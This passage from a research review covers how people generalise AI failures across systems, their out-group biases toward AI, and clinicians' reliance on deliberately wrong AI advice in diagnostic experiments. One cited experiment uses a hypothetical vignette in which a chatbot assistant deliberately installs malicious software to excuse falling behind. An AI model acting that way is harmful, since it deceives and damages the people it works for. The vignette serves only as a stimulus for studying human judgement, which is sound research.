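Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalize one algorithm's failure to others because they see algorithms as similar to each other, as they do members of other out-groups. Psychologists call this perception out-group homogeneity. The 502 participants in the experiment also rated how similar the algorithms or people doing this work across the country were to each other. Algorithms averaged 5.60 and people 4.46, a much larger difference than the one in expected failure. In a mediation analysis, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point effect on expected failure, or about 72%.

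Participants rated similarity after they had predicted the next failure, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The last row of the table is stronger evidence because the researchers changed perceived similarity instead of measuring it. They told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This cut the gap between algorithms and people from 0.89 points to 0.19, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The note did not describe how good the algorithms were, so it should not have changed a general belief that algorithms are bad at the job. But participants also read that it would be hard to put the algorithms in one homogeneous group, which comes close to telling them how to answer.

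Another experiment added human oversight. Participants who read that an algorithm working alone had failed in Michigan rated the likelihood of wrong calculations in Ohio at 5.39 when an algorithm would also decide there. They rated it at 4.30 when the algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, about the same as for a person replacing a failed person (4.60). Longoni and colleagues suggest that people no longer see the combination of person and machine as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. That expectation may be too optimistic, since the Greek teachers left much of the error in a wrong mark.

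None of these experiments separates the effect of being an outsider from the effect of being a machine. People might think algorithms are alike because they see them as an out-group, or because algorithms are manufactured. For example, a driver whose brakes fail worries about other cars of the same model, and group identity isn't needed to explain that worry.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, they too found that people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, but they attribute this to the belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. Reich and colleagues found that the same belief led consumers to avoid algorithms that had made mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks that no algorithm can learn already thinks algorithms are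 alike in an important way. But they suggest different remedies, because stressing that two systems come from different makers would not reassure an operator who believes that neither can learn.

### Comparing machines with narrower human groups

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) helps to separate the two. Some of its 720 participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, who deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant who installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general were to act immorally.

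The bad behaviour raised the rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was larger for chatbots (1.19 points compared with 0.82), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Presumably few participants were personal assistants themselves, so the human group was also a kind of out-group. We would expect roughly this result if the spread of blame depends mainly on whether people belong to the group themselves.

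In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated both AIs in general and humans in general. This time the AI's bad behaviour lowered opinions of all AIs, while the human's did not affect opinions of all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it could also reflect how many more humans than AIs the participants knew. One stranger's misconduct is very weak evidence about eight billion people. The two experiments also differed in the assistant's name, the breadth of the group and whether participants rated both groups, so it is unclear why their results differed. Both measured moral opinions, and an operator who thinks a system behaves immorally can still rely on its arithmetic.

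### When algorithms really do fail alike

Whether transference is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. Suppose that one system in ten has a serious fault, and that a second system has probability s of sharing the design of the first, and therefore its faults. If the designs differ, the second system's chance of a fault is still 10%. After the first system turns out to be faulty, the probability that the second is faulty is:

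s + (1 − s) × 0.10

With nothing in common (s = 0), the probability stays at 10%. It rises to 37% if s is 0.3, and to 100% for a copy of the same program. A person who expects the next algorithm to fail may be reasoning correctly from a high value of s. Lowering one's expectation of failure after hearing that states use different contractors, as some participants did, is also consistent with the formula.

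Longoni and colleagues consider the high value unjustified for government systems, because agencies buy them from various suppliers or build their own. But systems from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which hospitals and agencies are most likely to want.

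Different AI systems may fail in the same way because developers rely on the same datasets and foundation models (large models that can be adapted for many products). Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* reports that researchers at the university's institute for human-centred AI had conjectured that this would lead to some people getting a bad result from every system they encountered. Their later study of commercial systems also found racial disparities in the predictions of dermatology models that did not occur in those of human dermatologists. A dermatologist who had seen one such model fail on dark skin would have good reason to check the next one for the same weakness.

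That reaction is narrower than the one in the experiments. A flaw in one skin-cancer tool is some evidence about another tool trained on similar photographs, but almost none about a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The operators of the simulated process plants mentioned earlier distinguished between controllers in this way, but participants in the benefits experiments had only a news story and the word "algorithm" to judge by.

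### Implicit prejudice against machines

A participant who expects algorithms to fail alike can state and defend that belief. In *Prejudiced against the Machine?*, Turel and Kalhan (2023) looked for a less deliberate reaction. They propose that people have an unconscious bias against AI as a different and threatening "species" whose behaviour is unknown, and that people try to overrule this bias when they receive advice but only partly succeed.

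Questionnaires are poor at detecting a bias that people do not know they have, so Turel and Kalhan used the implicit association test in two studies, with 675 and 317 participants. In this test, people use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. If they are faster when AI shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers infer that they associate AI with something bad. Participants were willing to rely on algorithmic advice to some degree, but those with a stronger implicit bias were less willing. As people learned how well the algorithm performed, the bias had less influence on whether they relied on it. Turel and Kalhan tested and rejected alternative explanations in two further studies, with 255 and 332 participants.

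This work measured reliance on advice, so it bears more directly on deference than the benefits experiments do. It also suggests that prejudice should matter most when operators get little feedback. A forecaster who learns each day whether yesterday's forecast was right soon has better evidence than a vague unease about machines. A radiologist who seldom learns the final diagnosis has much less evidence and might remain influenced by the initial bias for years, although applying the experiments to radiology is an inference.

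A bias that fades with evidence is also hard to distinguish from a low initial estimate of the machine's accuracy, because both would reduce reliance at first and have less effect later. The association test gives some reason to prefer the prejudice explanation, since it measures people's reaction to AI in general rather than their estimate of one system's accuracy. But people may have unpleasant associations with AI because they have read about its failures, in which case the prejudice partly reflects evidence.

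### AI from one's own group or a rival one

In *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents*, Sun, Xu and Xu (2024) used a trust game to study how group membership and humanlikeness affect trust in an AI. In the usual version of the game, a player decides how much money to give a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. The player gains from giving a large sum only if the partner reciprocates. One study took place in a Chinese laboratory and another online in the United States, with 160 participants each. In both, people trusted the AI more when it was presented as a member of their own group rather than another, and when it was presented as humanlike. In the American study, a feeling of emotional connection explained part of the effect.

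The results suggest that group labels can affect how people treat machines, which would be surprising if people saw all AI as one out-group. But trusting a partner with money depends on expecting goodwill, while following a diagnosis depends mainly on expecting it to be accurate. Giving a hospital's software a local name might make doctors like it more without changing any of their readings.

Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, measured advice-taking directly. They cite earlier experiments in which people cooperated more with a robot whose programmers shared their nationality, and were more willing to interact with a robot whose colour marked it as one of their group. In their own experiments, psychology students at Western Sydney University played an on-screen shell game in which they tried to track an object hidden under one of three moving cups. Two identical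 humanoid robots sat beside them. One supposedly ran an algorithm by psychologists at the students' own university, and the other an algorithm by engineers in Cape Town. A hidden experimenter controlled both. The students gave an answer, heard the robots' answers and could then change their own.

In the first experiment, 18 students clearly preferred their own university's robot. They sat about 14 centimetres closer to it, and 15 of them chose it for a further task, but they were no more likely to take its advice than the other robot's. Agreement between the robots did influence them. They changed their answer 54% of the time when both robots gave the same answer and it differed from theirs, compared with 22% for a robot on its own. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the group label.

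The second experiment, with 72 students, had each robot advise alone and made one of the two less accurate (70% correct instead of 90%). Students followed the Cape Town robot less often when it performed poorly, but poor performance had no reliable effect on how often they followed their own university's robot. This matches social identity theory's prediction that people hold mistakes against outsiders more than against members of their own group. However, students rated the less accurate robot as less intelligent and less trustworthy when it came from their own university, and sat further from it. This is the black sheep effect in the paper's title, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than a disappointing outsider.

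People can also rate one another differently without treating one another differently. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 52 students play an aggressive game in groups. The students rated an unfair member of their own group worse than an unfair outsider, but did not retaliate more against the group member.

The students in the robot experiments never learned which answers were right, so they could not have counted the robots' errors. They could, however, notice that the less accurate robot disagreed with them more often. The experiments may therefore show how people respond to an outsider that keeps contradicting them, rather than one that keeps being wrong. The robots also differed in more than group membership, because psychologists who study vision and engineers who study motion might not seem equally qualified to follow a cup.

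### AI as an alternative to human opponents

People often prefer AI to human sources of political information, which suggests that they don't avoid it as they would a rival human group. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that a nationally representative sample of 1,054 Americans preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In a fact-checking experiment with 284 people, participants preferred AI to supporters of the opposing party (d = 0.47) and even to supporters of their own (d = 0.23), although they recognised that the sources were equally competent.

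The preference for AI depended on the subject matter. When 277 people sorted shapes, where party is irrelevant, they still preferred AI to political opponents (d = 0.19) but not to members of their own party. People seem to use AI as a neutral party, and neutrality matters more for a disputed political claim than for a shape. People can therefore see a machine as an outsider, in the sense of the 1.86 rating, without seeing it as an opponent. However, participants were choosing whom to consult, so the experiments do not show how much weight they would give an AI's answer that contradicted their own.

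*Trusting and Working with Robots* (You and Robert, 2024) uses relational demography theory to explain why someone might prefer a robot to a human colleague. The theory holds that differences between people affect whether they trust each other and want to work together. On this view, an operator's opinion of the human alternative matters as much as their opinion of the machine. A junior doctor who feels unwelcome among senior colleagues might consult a program first for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

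How neutral people consider an AI also depends on whose interests its neutrality would serve. *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) found that liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making when the policy leaned conservative, and conservatives when it leaned liberal. Each side also considered the AI more impartial in those cases. The researchers suggest that people welcome AI if it might disrupt an arrangement they oppose, and resist it if it might disrupt one they support. They did not find the same pattern for other kinds of policy adviser. The study measured attitudes to having AI in the process, and participants did not have to act on its advice.

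### Agreement as a sign of membership

Whether an adviser agrees with people may affect group feeling more than whether it is a human or an AI. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues asked 500 people to judge whether a briefly shown cloud of dots contained more or fewer than a given number (*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, 2025). Participants then learned that another participant or an AI had made the same judgement or the opposite one, and divided points in ways that could favour or disadvantage the other party. The researchers had expected people to discriminate more against the AI.

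People favoured an agent that had agreed with them, and to the same extent whether it was human or AI. On scales from −12 to +12, where 0 means no favouritism, the estimated difference between human and AI was 0.05 (interval −0.52 to 0.61). Participants' stated trust in AI and familiarity with it did not predict how they divided the points. The task was artificial, since an AI has no use for points and the instructions for the two groups differed only in what they called the agent. But it fairly tested the effect of the label alone, which did not provoke discrimination here.

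The finding suggests that an AI adviser may look least like a member of the team when it disagrees with the operator, which is the only time its advice can correct the operator. Zhuang and colleagues measured generosity, so they cannot say whether disagreement also makes people less receptive to advice. Steain and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with that possibility, because the robot that lost influence was an outsider that often disagreed.

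### From attitudes to advice

The outcomes in these experiments range from moral ratings to changed answers, and they are not interchangeable.

| What participants did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Relied on advice or rejected it | Turel and Kalhan; Steain and colleagues |
| Chose whom to consult | *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* |
| Entrusted money or divided points | Sun and colleagues; Zhuang and colleagues |
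| Predicted failures or reported attitudes | Longoni and colleagues; Dai and colleagues; Manoli and colleagues; Cornil and colleagues |

Algorithmic transference, the best-documented effect of the group, belongs to the last row. Longoni and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to apply for benefits after a failure elsewhere, and people were more reluctant if an algorithm would handle the claim. The expectation that the algorithm would fail accounted for only 24 to 30% of that reluctance. The rest may have come from a dislike of having a machine decide one's income.

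A welfare screener who reads about a scandal in another state may have two years of experience with her own system, which should count for more than the news story. The story is likely to affect her most when her agency has just installed the system. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much weight operators give one system's advice before and after telling them that an unrelated system has failed. A comparison group would learn about a human adviser's failure instead.

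Chen, Shan and Yang (2026), in *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, have registered a trial that compares machines with human outsiders. It has 600 participants and is planned to end in December 2026. Participants act as employers and divide tasks between a human from their own group and one of four alternatives: another human from that group, a human outsider, an AI from their own group, or an AI outsider. In one half of the trial, the groups are political parties, and the researchers use AI models that an earlier study rated as leaning toward one party or the other. In the other half, the groups are based on whether participants prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky.

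The workers' earnings per task vary over 22 rounds, so the researchers can calculate how much profit an employer gives up to favour a worker. If employers give up money to avoid the human outsider but not the AI from their own group, the group label matters more than being human. If they avoid both AIs equally, being a machine matters more. However, employers are choosing who does the work, and a person may be willing to give an AI a task but ignore the same AI when it contradicts their judgement.

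## Clinicians judging simulated cases with AI advice

Unlike most participants in the experiments so far, clinicians have a professional opinion to weigh against the advice they receive. Researchers test them on scans with a confirmed diagnosis or on vignettes (short descriptions of a patient), and often make some of the advice wrong on purpose. In some experiments, clinicians followed most of the wrong advice. In others, they rejected it along with much of the correct advice.

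### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), the best-known of these experiments, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

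Those rates imply that inexperienced readers got about 62% of the 40 images right and very experienced readers about 71%. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every one, and very experienced readers did only slightly better than if they had done so. The inexperienced readers rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions and failed to catch most of the wrong ones.

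The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% is between correct and incorrect AI suggestions, not between reading with AI and reading alone, so some radiologists might have misgraded the same 12 images without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports that second comparison, with nine readers examining 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. Some marks falsely identified a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst.

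Inexperienced readers judged the scans that the AI falsely marked unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. They would probably have suspected something in 11 of the other 23 readings anyway, so the false marks account for about 12. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 unremarkable readings to 14 with the AI, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

Neither experiment tests whether readers followed the suggestions because they came from a machine, but Gaube and colleagues' label experiment, described earlier, does. Radiologists thought less of advice labelled as AI than of advice labelled as a colleague's, but were about equally accurate with both. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) add that sizeable groups of both radiologists and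 less specialised physicians in that experiment repeatedly followed wrong advice. The radiologists' low opinion of AI advice apparently did little to stop them from following it when it was wrong.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

A language model explains its advice in fluent prose, which may make a mistake harder to spot than a wrong grade beside a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They tested whether physicians trained in AI would still be misled by a language model's mistakes.

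All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical sources. Half got the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half got them with errors that the researchers had planted in three. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

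| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with planted errors | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which typically accounts for other differences between the groups. With only 22 physicians in each group, one could easily have more able or experienced members by chance. When an adjustment widens a gap, as it does here, the usual reason is that the lower-scoring group would otherwise have been expected to do better, so the raw averages probably understate the harm. Both raw differences lie inside the adjusted intervals, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

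Even the adjusted average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the vignettes had no planted error and, as the medical digest NEJM Clinician reports, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the harm was confined to the three altered vignettes, scores fell by about 28 points on each. If it was also confined to physicians who looked at the advice, and the others were otherwise similar, scores among those who looked fell by about 40 points on each altered vignette.

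Every participant had taken the training, so the trial could not measure its effect. The course may have prevented an even larger loss. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Warning cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the harm in their next trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating of each case's recommendation, shown with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

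The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a little over half of the 14 points by which planted errors had lowered scores in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The interval ranges from a very small benefit to one nearly as large as the original drop.

Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more or less cautious overall, but only the traffic light could identify a bad recommendation. A green light may also have persuaded physicians to use correct advice they would otherwise have ignored. Separate scores for the altered and unaltered vignettes would show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from accepting correct advice.

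A physician who drops a recommendation because of a red light may just be deferring to the three other models that rated it. That works as long as those models recognise the mistake. In this trial the researchers wrote the mistakes, so the rating models had a good chance of spotting them. They may do worse with ChatGPT's own mistakes, because different language models often make the same ones, as noted earlier. The rating models could then give a mistake a green light, and the physician would have even less reason to question it.

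### Physicians who revised their decisions

Following advice can also correct serious mistakes, as Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing a strange tired feeling and shortness of breath after a walk. The actor was a white man for some physicians and a Black woman for others, but the script was the same. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could question the model themselves.

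The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians chose it at first, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days and 26% would have asked the patient to return in a week. After the advice, average accuracy over the four questions rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient. Much of the gain came from the first question.

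No group answered twice without advice, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written description of a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to find it themselves in an image. Goh and colleagues think this advantage is unlikely to explain the result, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

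ChatGPT's advice was less stable than the experiment suggests. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. That advice would have given a physician who had already chosen the stress test no reason to reconsider. Experiments that count only changed answers don't capture the harm done when wrong advice confirms a mistake the operator has already made.

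Emergency doctors in Turkey were also willing to act on corrections from AI. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 of them to examine 20 chest x-rays for air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The doctors first said whether they suspected the condition, then saw the output of an AI tool already in use at one hospital and said whether they would order a CT scan. In the subtle cases, doctors first answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of these (62%) they said they would order a scan after seeing the AI's mark.

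Every AI output in this experiment was correct, so the experiment did not test whether the doctors would have resisted a false mark. Its before-and-after comparison is also imprecise, because the two questions were different and about 30% of the answer pairs were inconsistent. The share of healthy patients for whom doctors would order a scan rose by nearly six percentage points after the AI marked nothing. The wording of the questions probably caused at least some of that rise and may also have inflated the figure for the missed cases.

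### Dermatologists who kept their own answer

Dermatologists in Germany responded very differently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025), 223 of them, with an average of 15 years of experience, judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each image on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not that the researchers had picked five images at random and made the AI misclassify them.

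The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65% with the AI's advice. They would have scored 79% if they had always adopted its answer.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer matched the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

Both rates are lower than the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets. The dermatologists usually kept their right answers, but mainly because they kept nearly all their answers. By these counts, they gave up right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

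That last comparison is probably unfair to the dermatologists because of how the study scored the slider. It counted positions from 61 to 100 as "malignant", from 1 to 40 as "benign", and anything in between as wrong. Suppose a lesion is malignant. A dermatologist who starts at 70 and moves to 58 after wrong advice has gone from right to wrong. One who starts at 30 and moves to 58 after right advice has moved more than twice as far, but the study still counts the answer as wrong. The dermatologists moved slightly further toward right advice than toward wrong advice when measured by the weight of advice.

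Overconfidence could explain why the participants changed their answers so little. If a dermatologist is right 64% of the time and errs independently of a system that is 80% accurate, the system will be right in about 69% of their disagreements. If she believes she is right 90% of the time, she will estimate that the system is right in only 31% of them and keep her answer. The participants got no feedback until they had finished, so nothing in the task would have corrected such a belief. However, Küper found that they tended to be more confident when they were right, so their confidence carried some information about individual cases.

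Physicians have also underused a language model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians scored much lower when a chatbot's advice contained errors. The results are compatible because one trial measured the benefit of adding GPT-4 and the other measured the harm of adding errors. Together they suggest that physicians accepted some of the chatbot's mistakes without fully benefiting from its accuracy.

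### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

An operator is most likely to catch advice that is obviously dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen showing AI recommendations. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses the AI recommended, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

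Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for extreme doses. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, and the 29% excludes them. Doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, so some of those requests were not prompted by the AI's mistake.

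Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily an error, because nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis and competent doctors can choose different ones. The 29% therefore includes reasonable disagreement as well as underreliance.

The doctors' own doses were less reassuring, because their weight of advice was not significantly different for safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor who plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour and moves 30% of the way to the advice would prescribe 112 if the AI recommends 140, and 220 if it recommends 500. A doctor could therefore refuse to let the AI give its dose and still prescribe far more than planned. With only 76 unsafe trials, though, the experiment might have missed a moderate difference in the weights.

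### Advice that clinicians distrusted and still accepted

Choudhury and colleagues measured trust and acceptance separately in an online pilot with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation attributed to an AI. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it. They then learned whether it had been right and gained or lost ten points.

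The clinicians rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point scale, before they knew which were wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16% of the right ones, or 13% excluding decisions they failed to record in time.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. On average, right recommendations were rated only about 0.4 standard deviations higher than wrong ones. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong recommendation would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one almost 40% of the time. Many wrong recommendations were therefore plausible enough to accept. A person can also accept a recommendation they doubt because they have no better idea, especially when they can only accept or reject it.

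Feedback did not seem to help. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, even though they had already seen the AI fail. The vignettes were not in random order, so the later mistakes may have been harder to spot. Still, one might expect people to become more selective after learning that the AI was wrong about half the time. Choudhury and colleagues did not record what participants would have diagnosed alone, so it is unknown how many of the 374 acceptances replaced a correct opinion.

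### Experience and specialty

More experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to very large. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest differences, among 21 clinicians who judged whether children had autism. The researchers' software underlined behaviours in a child's medical records that matched the diagnostic criteria, and suggested a diagnosis.

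| Experiment | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 46% |
| Aneurysm detection | Fall in "unremarkable" readings after a false mark | 40 points | 0 points |
| Leroy and colleagues | Correct diagnoses despite a wrong suggestion | 0% | 67% |
| Festor and colleagues | Unsafe recommendations stopped | 79% | 83% |
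| Küper | Gain in accuracy with advice | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

The apparently large effect in the autism study is based on very few decisions. The published percentages imply that the trainees made four diagnoses when given a wrong suggestion and the fully trained clinicians made six. The aneurysm experiment had only nine readers across three levels of experience. Neither the intensive-care doctors nor the dermatologists differed reliably by experience on the measures in the table.

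Experience can reduce overreliance in two ways. An experienced reader may recognise a harmless artery variation that a trainee would mistake for an aneurysm, and so reject the AI's false marks while still accepting true ones. Or the reader may follow less advice of any kind. An experiment that includes only wrong advice cannot distinguish between these explanations. Küper's results fit the second one better. Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the system less and were less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, yet their own answers were no more accurate.

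Junior intensive-care doctors could also guard against unsafe advice by asking for help. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. Counting these requests, Festor and colleagues found that juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. This protection depends on a senior doctor being available, and trainees judging a vignette on a computer usually have nobody to ask.

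Specialty matters because it determines whether the operator can form an opinion without the advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a skin disease study in which people without medical training followed AI explanations whether they were right or wrong, while primary care clinicians caught the errors. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's explanation against it, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. However, the groups did different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed possible skin diseases.

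The same problem affects comparisons between experiments. The dermatologists, who resisted advice, classified images from their own specialty, while the mostly nurse sample, which accepted half of the wrong advice, judged general medical vignettes that required a diagnosis, which is often not a nurse's job. Because the tasks differed, these results do not show that dermatologists are more independent than nurses. To isolate the effect of specialty, researchers would have to give both groups the same cases and measure how well each does without advice.

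### Difficulty and ease of checking

Clinicians have more reason to want advice on difficult cases, but bad advice is also harder to recognise on them. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants trusted recommendations less on cases they found difficult. In an exploratory analysis, they were also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones on those cases.

An error is easy to catch if it is visible in the advice itself. The intensive-care doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor afterward. They probably recognised an extreme dose from the number alone. To catch a dose that was normal for most patients but wrong for this one, they would have had to return to the chart. Their success with extreme doses is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle subtler errors.

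Checking is also easier when the clinician can order another test. The Turkish emergency doctors could use a CT scan to find out whether their own reading or the AI's was right. That may be one reason they acted on the AI's correction much more often than the German dermatologists, who had only the image and could not take a biopsy. A scan costs money and exposes the patient to radiation, but a doctor can order one without admitting that the first reading was wrong.

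Explanations of AI advice have helped clinicians in some studies but not in others. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with an AI's predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. Küper cites an earlier study in which explanations increased clinicians' trust but not their accuracy. The primary care clinicians in the skin-disease study did best with a prediction alone. The intensive-care doctors did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, so the explanations probably did not help them identify it.

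An explanation helps a clinician catch errors only if the clinician can check it against something else. A dermatologist can look at the picture to verify that a mole's border is irregular, but a fluent paragraph about why a disease is likely may repeat the same mistake as the diagnosis it supports. Zewe reports that people deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis, much as students in the soldier-detection experiments did when they saw the detector's result first. The researchers therefore suggest that the operator should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Küper's dermatologists did this and hardly changed their minds, so the remedy for overreliance can lead to underreliance.

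### Differences from clinical practice

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough wrong advice to study.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40, after ten correct |
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | 44 | 3 of 6, in one group only |
| Küper | 223 | 5 of 24 |
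| Festor and colleagues | 38 | 2 of 6 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 | 11 of 21 |
| Cırıl and colleagues | 231 | None |

The overall harm depends heavily on how often the system errs. If the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment kept the same accuracy on right and wrong suggestions, their overall accuracy would be 62% with a system that errs in 30% of cases and 77% with one that errs in 5%. But those rates might change, because radiologists who see an error once a month may stop looking for errors and catch a smaller share than in the experiment. The errors planted in the experiment may also be easier or harder to recognise than a real system's errors.

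Small samples make the subgroup results especially uncertain, because even hundreds of readings from nine people reflect only those nine people's habits. How researchers count automation bias can add to the uncertainty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

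No patient could be harmed in any of these experiments, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. A physician paid to complete an online survey may accept a plausible answer that she would investigate on a ward. A doctor wearing eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite knows she is being watched and may be unusually careful. On a real ward, the same doctor would have more patients to see and might be legally responsible for the outcome. She could also re-examine the patient or wait a few hours to see whether the treatment works, which a vignette does not allow.

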